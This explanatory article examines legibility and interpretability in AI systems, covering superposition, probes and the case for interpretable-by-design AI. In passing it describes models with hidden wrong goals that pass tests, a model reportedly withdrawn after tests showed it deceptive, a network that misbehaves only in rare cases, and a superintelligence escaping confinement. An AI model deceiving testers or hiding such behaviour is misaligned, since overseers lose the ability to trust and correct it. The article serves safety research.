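# Legibility as a design goal: can an aligned AI system be built so that people understand it throughout?

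## What legibility means and why trained systems lack it

The legibility of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well a given person can use the system's own parts or records to work out what it does and why. Ordinary software is fairly legible because programmers write its instructions and name its parts. The most capable AI systems have little legibility because their developers train them on data instead of writing their rules, and study the result afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, lists the poorly understood inner workings of models among the technical reasons why their risks are hard to manage.

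Some researchers propose instead to build systems that people can understand from the beginning. Much of the interest in this comes from concern about alignment. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. People disagree about whether alignment requires legibility and what trade-offs legibility involves. Both questions depend on what exactly a trained system lacks, and seeing this requires a rough knowledge of how training works.

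### How training works

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended. The units between input and output are called hidden units, although a developer can print every weight and activation.

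Training starts from random weights and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the outputs are on average. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write its standard loss as

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A right token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent does the rest. Software computes for every weight how the loss would change if that weight went up a little, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new text. In the first and largest phase of training, according to the *International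 AI Safety Report 2026*, models go through billions or trillions of examples in this way, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The formula contains nothing about the model except its predictions. No term depends on whether a unit stands for something a person could name. Two networks that predict equally well therefore have the same loss, however different they are inside. As Lehman and Stanley (2026) put it in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, performance alone underspecifies the representation, which is how a network encodes information in its activations.

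Their simplest case is the function |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number. One can build it by hand from two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x. Each unit passes a positive input through and turns a negative one into zero, so their outputs add up to |x| for every number. Multiplying the sum by a final weight k gives k|x|, so changing that one weight makes both arms of the V-shaped graph steeper or flatter together. Most ReLU networks that learn the function from examples match |x| on the interval covered by the training data but do not extend it systematically beyond that interval. Changing one of their weights alters the curve without any coherent pattern.

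### One function, two sets of units

An even smaller case needs only school algebra. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output 3a + b. In the plain version, one hidden unit holds a, another holds b, and the output weights are 3 and 1. For the mixed version, replace these hidden units with a sum unit, s = a + b, and a difference unit, d = a − b, and set the output weights to 2 and 1. The output is then

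2s + d = 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b.

With a = 2 and b = 5, the plain network computes 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. The mixed network holds 7 and −3 and computes 2 × 7 − 3 = 11. Both networks compute the same function, so neither a test of outputs nor a loss that depends only on outputs can distinguish them.

No unit in the mixed network holds a alone. Switching units off, a common way to find out what they do, does not help much either. In the plain network, setting the a unit to zero removes 3a and leaves b untouched. In the mixed network, setting the sum unit to zero leaves a − b, so the influence of a shrinks to a third and that of b changes sign. The task of computing 3a + b is as simple as before, so the opacity comes from the representation. Difficulty in reading a trained model therefore does not show that what the model does is beyond human understanding.

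Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the general form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiplying a layer's values by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, gives the network different units without changing the model's output. In the example, M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its inverse turns the output weights (3, 1) into (2, 1). Infinitely many matrices are invertible, so the same network can be written in infinitely many ways.

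This freedom exists only where values pass straight into the next weighted sum. A ReLU on the difference unit would turn −3 into 0, and the output would be 14. Elhage and colleagues argue that because such functions act on units one at a time, they can encourage units to line up with meaningful properties of the input, though they don't guarantee it. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, no such function acts on the main channel that carries information from layer to layer.

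Mixing of this kind loses no information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-degree turn after which every unit responds to two properties at once. This turn is the same as the step from a and b to s and d, apart from a reflection and a change of scale, and turning back restores the original exactly. If all opacity were like this, finding the right coordinates would be enough to make a system legible.

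There is some evidence that not all networks are like this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the behaviour of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same layout but started from random weights, and learned by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture until the two skulls looked the same. In the bred network, the symmetry of the face appears in early layers, and particular units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the copy, nothing is symmetric before the last layer, and changing a weight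 only distorts the picture. To check whether this disorder came only from the axes they had chosen, the researchers viewed the copy in a different set of coordinates and moved its weights in random directions, but the disorder remained.

These are tiny networks that each draw one picture, and the skull is a notable find among the thousands of images that Picbreeder's visitors discovered. For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely on analogy and odd behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Six trials on an old model are weak evidence about language models in general. The skull works much better as an existence proof, because an orderly and a disorderly network can produce the same output, and gradient descent on that output arrived at the disorderly one.

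### Superposition

In the cases so far, the loss favors neither readable nor unreadable units. Superposition can make it favor unreadable ones. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent many features. A feature is a property of the input, such as mentioning a dog or being in French.

Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share one unit. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the unit holds French minus dog. A positive value means French, a negative value means dog, and zero means neither. This fails only for French texts about dogs, because the two features cancel and the unit reads zero. If each feature occurs independently in 10 per cent of texts, both occur together in 1 per cent. Each of those texts produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected squared error is 0.02. A network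 that reserved the unit for French and always output "no dog" would be wrong about dogs in 10 per cent of texts, an expected squared error of 0.1. In general, if each feature has frequency p, the expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.

Elhage and colleagues' main result is that training does find such arrangements. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and varied how rare the features were. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.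 Larger spaces have far more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

Superposition makes a network harder to read than a change of coordinates does. When the French-dog unit holds 0, the text may have both features or neither, and no method of reading that unit can tell which. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of this unit accounts for only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, although the ReLU reading is almost always right when they are rare. A low score on a linear test therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the information.

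### Legible to whom, and when

The definition of legibility doesn't specify who is reading the system, at what level, with what question in mind, or at what stage of the system's life. A claim that a system is legible means little without these details.

The mixed network above is legible only to people who remember how to solve two equations. The engineers, auditors, regulators and users of a large system differ in what they can understand and in what they are allowed to see. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, discuss a proposal to match each institution's access to its role, on the ground that complete openness may be neither feasible nor desirable. A model that one specialist can understand after a month of work is somewhat legible, but a hospital that relies on the model still has to trust the specialist's explanation.

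People may try to understand an AI at the level of its weights, the concepts its activations encode, its chain of thought (the text a language model writes while working towards an answer), or the whole system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Someone could understand every concept inside the model and still not know what the system will do once it can search the web.

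It is far easier to find out whether a model registers that a text is French than whether it would behave the same way if nobody were checking. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the lowest, where some method can read the information from the activations, to the highest, where an account of the features predicts what happens in cases nobody fitted it to. The higher levels bear on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model in the way the explanation describes.

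As for stages, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, integration into a system, deployment, and monitoring and updates after deployment. For legibility a slightly different division is more useful, because the finished model is itself something to read:

| Stage | What a person would need to work out |
|---|---|
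| Data | What the examples contain and how the developer selected them |
| Training | What each phase changed in the model, and which data brought the change about |
| Finished model | How the parts produce a given output |
| Later updates | Whether an earlier account of the parts still holds |
| Deployment | What the model does in combination with filters, tools and other software |

Understanding a system "from start to finish" means understanding all five rows. Post-hoc interpretability, which studies a finished model that nobody trained to be understood, mostly concerns the third row. Updates have their own row because further training can undo a readable structure. Lehman and Stanley report that even the hand-built |x| network can lose its symmetry when the new slope is too far from the old one.

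### Neighbouring terms

Several other words often stand in for legibility, and each of them comes apart from it in practice.

Explainability concerns human-readable justifications for outputs, but these justifications can be false. SHAP, a popular method, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Sengupta and colleagues note that people can manipulate it to credit harmless inputs when the model relies on sensitive attributes. A rejected loan applicant would then receive a convincing but wrong explanation. Madsen and colleagues raise a similar concern about chains of thought, which may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer.

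Transparency, in the sense of disclosure, is about access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the model is still opaque because its parts have no meaning that a person can read off. The reverse case is a simple pricing formula that a company keeps secret but its staff understand well. The most advanced AI models have both problems, since outsiders also know little about how developers build and test them, and publishing that information would solve only the problem of access.

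The skull copy shows that a system can be predictable without being legible. All it does is produce one picture, so anyone can look up in advance what it will output for any pixel, but its inner units are a jumble. Conversely, a ten-line program that draws lottery numbers from physical noise is easy to read, but nobody can predict its output.

A system is verifiable if someone can prove that it meets a precisely stated requirement. Suppose an opaque network sets the dose of a drug pump, and a second component reduces any value above 10 to 10. Someone can prove in one line that the dose never exceeds 10, without knowing why the network chose 7 for a particular patient. A system can also be readable but impossible to verify, because the requirement people care about, such as treating customers fairly, can't be stated exactly.

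Legibility is not alignment either. A scoring rule that subtracts fifty points for a foreign surname is as legible as a rule can be.

### What counts as interpretable by design

If an explanation can be fluent and false, a builder needs a way to tell a readable system from an opaque one with a readable display attached. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal test. A method counts as intrinsic, or interpretable by design, if its readable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

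The plain network for 3a + b passes the test because doubling the value in the a unit raises the output by 3a. Suppose we add a meter to the mixed network that computes (s + d)/2 and is labeled "a". The meter is always correct, but it is a post-hoc device and fails the test, because the network computes 2s + d without it and changing its reading doesn't affect the output.

A system can pass this test even if its readable parts do not account for its whole output. Some designs preserve performance by sending part of the information through named concepts and the rest through a side channel. Gao and colleagues count these designs as intrinsic but concede that they give up some of the match between explanation and computation. A component can also lie on the path without being readable. The sum unit does, and modifying it changes the output, yet it matches neither input. The test therefore presupposes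 a judgement about which components are readable, and Gao and colleagues report that the field has no widely accepted definition or measure for this. Researchers mostly rely on proxies, such as how few connections a network uses, and a network can score well on these while its units still lack a stable meaning.

With that reservation, the survey sorts the existing designs by five principles: functional transparency, concept alignment, representational decomposability, explicit modularization, and latent sparsity induction. Concept alignment includes concept bottlenecks, which are layers of human-named concepts that a prediction must pass through. Latent sparsity induction includes training a network with most of its weights at zero.

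## The argument for understanding a system as it is built

Building a system to be legible takes deliberate effort and may cost performance, so people who favour it need a reason not to train first and study the result afterwards. Their main reason is an argument about safety. No single author puts it in exactly this form, but its parts recur in more than a decade of writing on AI risk:

1. A capable system with the wrong aims could do grave harm.
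2. Tests cannot cover the situations in which those aims would show.
3. Assurance must therefore rest on knowing how the system works.
4. Nobody can reliably recover that knowledge from a system whose makers built it without regard to legibility.

Conclusion: developers should build such a system to be legible from the outset.

The words "from the outset" depend entirely on premise 4. The first three premises alone give an equally good reason to study finished models.

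### Three versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were early advocates of AI that is "transparent to inspection", by which they mean legible rather than disclosed. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never receives anyone's race. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. An auditor has a better chance with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of explicit questions, or a Bayesian network, which links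 variables by stated probabilities. The auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses where applicants were born or used to live.

In this story a test exposed the discrimination, and legibility only helped to explain it. The argument for premises 2 and 3 comes later in the chapter, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because that would have required playing as well as it did, but they knew that it searched for moves that lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that engineers will be in a similar position with an AI that acts in many fields and meets situations nobody foresaw. They can't check its behaviour in every context, so they have to verify what it is trying to do. This requires the AI's aims to be legible, which is possible even if engineers can't predict a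 single action.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the engineering side of the argument in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). He found no consensus in the field, so he described a "common view". On this view, tests give some confidence in a system and transparency allows further checks, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. Neural networks and programs evolved by random variation and selection are mostly opaque, while systems that reason with hand-written logical statements are easier to inspect but less widely used. Muehlhauser concluded that people who want safe AI should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods transparent. The second recommendation shows that he did not rely on premise 4. He also added three important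 complications to the common view, concerning scale, categories and user interfaces.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes this argument furthest. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) distinguishes between making AI safe and making safe AI. People who try to make AI safe take the systems as given. He compares this to trying to make an alien spaceship safe for humanity after it has landed, which he considers hopeless. In a satirical history of aviation, he imagines an industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and when the regulator asks for proof of safety, the breeders lobby to abolish the rules. Russell argues that confident statements about current AI are impossible because of the technology that companies chose.

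### Well-founded AI

Russell calls his alternative well-founded AI. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* (2023), he defines it as AI whose workings, knowledge, goals and future actions people can understand rigorously. According to *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023), the basic elements of such a system would need an exact meaning, and its overall properties would have to follow from those of its components and how they fit together. The system would also need to run on verified software in a secure digital environment.

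His leading candidate for the basic elements is probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program states how a situation could have come about, including the chance events. General-purpose software then works backwards from observations to their likely causes. Russell gives an example from cybersecurity, in which dishonest people create many logins that recommend one another. These are its main lines, slightly simplified:

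| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| #Person ~ 10^N(3,1) | There are around a thousand people, give or take a factor of ten |
| H ~ Beta(20,1); Honest(x) ~ Boolean(H) | The share of honest people is unknown, but about 95 per cent on average |
| #Login(Owner=x): if Honest(x) then 1, else ~ 10^N(2,1) | An honest person has one login, and a dishonest one typically has around a hundred |
| Recommends(x,y), after a transaction: if Owner(x)=Owner(y) then Boolean(0.99) | After a transaction, a login recommends another login of the same owner 99 per cent of the time |

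Suppose that the evidence so far gives two logins a 10 per cent chance of having the same owner, and that logins of different owners recommend each other after 10 per cent of transactions. (Russell leaves both figures open.) If the first login recommends the second, the chance of a common owner rises to

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 52 per cent.

A second recommendation in the other direction takes it to 92 per cent. An analyst can trace this result to three stated numbers and work out how changing one of them would affect it. With 0.5 in place of 0.99, for instance, the two recommendations would give only 74 per cent.

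A reader can also find a mistake in the table before the program runs. According to the third line, an honest person has exactly one login. The program must therefore treat anyone who keeps separate logins for work and private use as certainly dishonest, and no evidence of good character can change that. A neural network could learn the same bad assumption from its data, but nobody could point to the line that contains it.

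Four lines about logins are very far from a general-purpose AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, which describes Russell's project, calls the approach an "alternative bet to modern deep learning", and that seems fair. The papers listed there include one on inference in probabilistic programs and one on what a chess-playing neural network has learned, but none describes a general-purpose system.

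### Premise 1: wrong aims

One can object that "aims" is a misleading word for what training produces. Russell himself asks in *Safe AI* whether language models form internal goals to imitate people better, and quotes Microsoft's answer, "We have no idea". A year later he argued more confidently that, because people pursue goals, the simplest way for a model to imitate them is to acquire goals too. He doesn't support this argument from simplicity with measurements.

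Premise 1 does not depend on it, however. Russell's other example is a social media algorithm that maximises clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Its objective therefore rewards manipulation, even if the algorithm has no wishes. The claim that a system "could do grave harm" is modest, and most of the disagreement is about whether developers would notice the problem in time.

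### Premise 2: what tests can establish

Tests can limit how high a system's failure rate plausibly is, provided the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, any p above about 0.003 is implausible, because it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. In general the limit is about 3/n. In an interview with Sinha, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct* (2026), Russell asked what probability of failure people would tolerate if failure meant human extinction, one in a million or one in a trillion. By this rule, establishing a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion.

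Software can be put through many trials, but it is harder to ensure that the trials resemble later use. Yudkowsky argued about this with the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky accepts statistical guarantees for repeated draws from the same barrel, but he worries about a change of context. For example, if an AI's goal is to produce smiles and it can do so only by making people happy, 10,000 trials in a row will show happy people. But it will no longer need the people once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly.

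Steinhardt and Amodei found this far-fetched. They thought an AI with such a crude goal would break down much earlier, because the world changes all the time and a useful system has to cope with that. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, and that its programmers are the ones who are mistaken. A learning system can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a wrong goal leads to no such failures. This seems right, and it means competence alone will not repair a goal. But it leaves open Steinhardt and Amodei's real question of how often a wrong goal would stay hidden through all the smaller changes of context that come first.

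In a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter gave a smaller and more exact example. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, putting smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeating this on both parts. It is usually fast, but on rare lists it becomes extremely slow. A version that always picks the first item is slowest when every item it picks is the smallest or largest one left. For 20 different items, 2^19 of the 20! possible orders cause this, or about 1 in 4.6 trillion. A thousand random tests will almost certainly miss these orders, but an attacker who has read the code can write one down.

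Another participant answered, correctly, that competent testers don't restrict themselves to random inputs. One of the slow cases is a list that is already in order, and an experienced tester would try it early because of what programmers know about quicksort. But the best tests of a system often come from partial knowledge of how it works, and testers of an opaque model have less of that knowledge.

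Tests do sometimes catch wrong aims. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after test results showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that tests never reveal such problems. Still, as Russell also pointed out to Sinha, without understanding a system one could prove that it is unsafe, but not that it is safe. One bad result is enough to prove it unsafe, whereas proving it safe would mean ruling out problems in every case nobody tried.

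Developers could instead start with weak systems and watch them closely as they improve. A commenter on *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* suggests educating an early AI in a setting like a preschool and giving it psychological evaluations before it becomes powerful. This plan also relies on legibility, because the AI's mind must still be simple and transparent enough to audit for deception. Monitoring a deployed system works without that condition, provided that harm builds up slowly and people can undo it. Russell would require built-in detectors and an off switch as a backup, but these are of little use if the first visible violation is already a catastrophe.

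### Premise 3: trust without understanding

People rely on many things that they don't understand. Muehlhauser describes the human brain as mostly a black box, yet passengers trust human pilots every day. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Russell often cites aeroplanes and medicines as models for AI, most recently in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), because companies may not sell either before meeting safety requirements. Aeroplanes are a better example for him than medicines, since a drug can meet its requirements through clinical trials while its mechanism is still poorly understood.

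Clinical trials work because their conditions are close to those of Yudkowsky's barrel. The participants resemble later patients, the molecule stays the same when the trial ends, and regulators can withdraw a drug that turns out badly. Pilots are tested by examiners with the same kind of brain, there is a long record of similar people doing the job, and a colleague usually sits in the next seat. Some AI systems can be tested in similar conditions. If a model looks for one disease in one type of scan, and the hospital's scans resemble those in the trial, a good trial may be all the assurance anyone needs. These conditions don't hold for an AI that keeps gaining abilities and meets situations unlike any in its tests.

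A second way around premise 3 is to limit what a system can do. The drug pump with a fixed maximum dose can't exceed that dose, however opaque its network is. Russell proposes something similar on a larger scale with what he calls formal oracles, in which the AI only chooses which mathematically correct step of reasoning to take next. Every step it can choose is correct, so nobody needs to understand how it chooses. Yudkowsky agrees that the origin of a valid proof doesn't matter, unless the proof comes from a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its confinement.

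Yudkowsky makes a further concession when Amodei asks, in the same conversation, whether a safe AI could include a vision system that works by statistical learning. He is basically happy with that if the vision system's algorithm is well understood and it makes no decisions. Parts that choose actions make him nervous, and parts that can modify the system make him much more so. So legibility matters most in the parts that choose actions or modify the system, when the system will be used in conditions that differ from testing and no external limit rules out the harm. This is a much narrower claim than premise 3, but it covers the systems that worry Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell.

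### Premise 4: whether understanding can come later

*Search versus design* gives a reason why explaining a system after it is built may not work. Designers make an artifact and a simple, accurate story about it at the same time, and if the story becomes too complicated, they change the artifact. A search, such as gradient descent, selects only for performance. Some of the results may have no simple, accurate story, in which case no later method could find one.

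Whether trained networks are like this is an empirical question, and the evidence from small cases is mixed. Simple algebra recovers a and b from the mixed network for 3a + b, whereas the copied skull remained disordered in the other coordinates that Kumar and colleagues tried. For large models there are mainly opinions about how far research has come. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it would need to be. They compare it with Deep Blue, whose engineers could have given the complete meaning of every number in the program. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in their success, is more confident. In *On optimism for interpretability*, it argues that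 researchers can build what is needed, and that the open question is whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Neither side claims that the tools are good enough now or that good enough tools are impossible.

Premise 4 is therefore best understood as the claim that the methods will not be reliable by the time developers deploy a dangerous system. Progress in examining finished models could make it false. Steinhardt thinks that the more technical safety research is done, the later in a system's development developers can add safety. Yudkowsky thinks that developers could reuse parts of an existing AI in a safe design, but probably could not fit a safe architecture onto the whole system afterwards. If he is right, even excellent tools for examining a finished model might only confirm that developers have to start again.

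### Readable parts and readable wholes

Even with all four premises true, the conclusion is useless if a system built from legible parts becomes illegible as it grows. This was Muehlhauser's first complication. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but he doubts the comparison means much at 100,000 of each. At one minute per rule, a person could read 100,000 rules in about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. But those rules form about 5 billion pairs, and checking each pair for a minute would take roughly 9,500 years without a break.

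The login example shows the same effect on a small scale. Anyone can learn to read the program's four lines, but the probability that two particular logins have the same owner depends on every way of dividing all the logins among owners. Ten logins can be divided in 115,975 ways. A particular conclusion from the program may therefore be too complicated for anyone to follow, even though the program's assumptions remain legible.

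Muehlhauser also points out that one can express the same probabilistic model in logic-based or Bayesian form, so these labels may not predict how transparent a system is. In a footnote he adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of variables that match no familiar concept isn't necessarily any clearer than a large neural network. Some of what people call transparency may also come from a good user interface. One participant in the LessWrong discussion warned that readable code has its own dangers, because reviewers will assume that it does what its variable names and comments suggest, and will test it less thoroughly.

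Russell's answer is his second requirement, that a system's properties should follow from its components and how they fit together. If each part affects the others only through a narrow connection with a stated meaning, nobody has to examine 5 billion pairs. Engineers check each part against its description, then check that the descriptions together give the desired result. For example, a program can confirm that a list of a million numbers is in order with only 999,999 comparisons of neighbours, and its author doesn't need to know how another part sorted them. A full check would also confirm that no number had gone missing. This approach works well when people can state what each part is for. It is much less clear how to divide general intelligence into such parts, and nobody has done it.

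The argument also requires that a legible system be capable enough to compete with opaque ones, a premise its proponents tend to leave out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked Muehlhauser about this. *Constructability*, a proposal to write advanced AI in plain code, gives a partial answer. It cites Stockfish, a superhuman chess program that was quite understandable and used no deep learning before 2020. Stockfish's rating rose by more than 700 points, enough to score about 98 per cent against the older version, while its code stayed about the same length. Chess is a narrow task, though, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network because it made the program stronger.

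### A readable program with a bad objective, and an opaque one with a good one

Two thought experiments help separate legibility from alignment. In the first, a hospital wants patients to recover faster and asks a programmer for a system that plans treatment and discharge. The programmer writes 300 lines of plain code with accurate comments. For each patient, the program estimates the length of stay under every option and picks the shortest, so it sends people home while they are still ill.

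This program is completely legible and still misaligned. Legibility helps only if someone reads the objective, realises that early discharge satisfies it, and has the authority to change it. The second step is the difficult one, because a short stay sounds like a sensible goal for a hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that being able to read what goes on in a trained model doesn't by itself let anyone arrange it as they like.

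In the second thought experiment, the programmer corrects the objective, and the program now does what the hospital intends in every situation, including those nobody tested. An engineer turns it into a neural network with the same output for every input, mixes its units with invertible matrices wherever the layers allow this, and deletes the matrices and the original code. The network is just as aligned as the program was, because its behaviour hasn't changed, but nobody can read it any more. So legibility is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.

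The hospital still has a problem if somebody hands it this network without explaining where it came from. Another network could behave identically except in one rare combination of circumstances, in which it does something terrible. Suppose the staff consider it equally likely that they have the good network or the bad one. The good network always passes the whole set of tests, while the bad one passes it 99 per cent of the time because the tests seldom include the rare combination. A clean result then raises the probability that the hospital has the good network from 50 to only 50.3 per cent.

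If we add an inspection of the network's insides that approves 95 per cent of good networks and 20 per cent of bad ones, approval raises the probability that the network is good to about 83 per cent. If the inspection approved 90 per cent of bad networks, the figure would be about 52 per cent. Legibility is therefore evidence of alignment, but the evidence is weaker the more often explanations wrongly reassure people. When testing can't tell the two networks apart and no external limit prevents the harm, legibility may be the only strong evidence available.

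Understanding a system as it is built also helps its developers correct faults, and an inspection at the end can't replace that. If the final inspection rejects the network, the hospital knows not to use it, but not how to get a better one. With the 300-line program, a reader who notices the bad objective can correct it on the spot. Developers who locate a fault in a trained model would still have to find a change to the data or the training that removes it and leaves the rest intact.

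## What can be learned by examining a finished model

People who study a finished neural network have advantages that biologists lack. They can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Goodfire counts this access among its main reasons for optimism. The hard part is distinguishing an account of what the network does from one that fits only the cases examined.

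### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, some with a certain property and some without it, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, though the model may never use that information.

A probe can recover information from a network that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose a lender's network receives three numbers, a, b and c, where c is the applicant's number of children, and outputs the credit score 3a + b. Three hidden units copy the three inputs, and their output weights are 3, 1 and 0. A probe on the third unit recovers the number of children perfectly for every applicant. With a = 2, b = 5 and c = 4, the score is 11. Deleting the first unit lowers it to 5, but deleting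 the third doesn't change this or any other applicant's score. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would wrongly accuse the lender of scoring parents differently.

Language models also contain information they do not use. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which probes detected unused properties that the model had carried along from its input words. In other studies, probes scored well even on randomised representations.

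A probe can still be a good detector even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. That is enough for a company that only wants to know when a user asks about explosives. But whether the model uses the information matters when someone offers the probe as an explanation of what the model did.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models. They propose two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first is agreement, which means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Let Δ be the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that one can work out from the explanation alone, before running the altered model. For every intervention in a stated set, the explanation has to satisfy

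|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The claim that the credit score depends on children fails this test, because it predicts some change when the third unit goes, and the observed change is zero. The output weights pass it exactly, with predicted changes of −6 for the first unit and 0 for the third.

The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training included the altered states that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them. Suppose a model predicts infections from a patient's age and body temperature, and someone sets the temperature to 0°C to find out how much it matters. The model processes this as an actual body temperature rather than a missing value, and no patient in the training data had such a temperature. The output may change a great deal, but the change has little to do with how the model makes predictions for real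 patients.

Validity is stricter than it needs to be. The lender's network was never trained with a unit missing, yet deleting the third unit still gives the right answer. Guide Labs also has a stake in this definition, since its own models are built to satisfy it and most ordinary models aren't. But the worry behind it is reasonable. When an intervention puts a model into an unfamiliar state and the output changes, it is hard to tell whether it changed because the altered part was important or only because the state was unfamiliar.

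### Removing parts of the input

Many explanations of individual outputs assign each part of the input a score. For a language model, the score of token i is

score of token i = ℓ(whole text) − ℓ(text without token i),

where ℓ is the number the model computes for its chosen output before converting it into a probability. "Without" is the awkward word here. A language model needs something in every position, so researchers put in zeros, a random token or an arbitrary marker, and Madsen and colleagues object that a standard model has not learned to treat any of these as missing information. The method can therefore fail validity. They avoid the problem by hiding tokens throughout training, so that the model learns what to do when one is absent.

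Another common approach leaves the inputs in place and computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. The gradient can disagree with the effect of removing the input. For example, the output of a unit that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears not to matter, but setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

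Agreement also depends on which interventions are in the set. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The scores are correct for single removals, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither input matters, because removing both changes the output.

For images, gradient methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. The maps indicate which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

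### Sparse autoencoders

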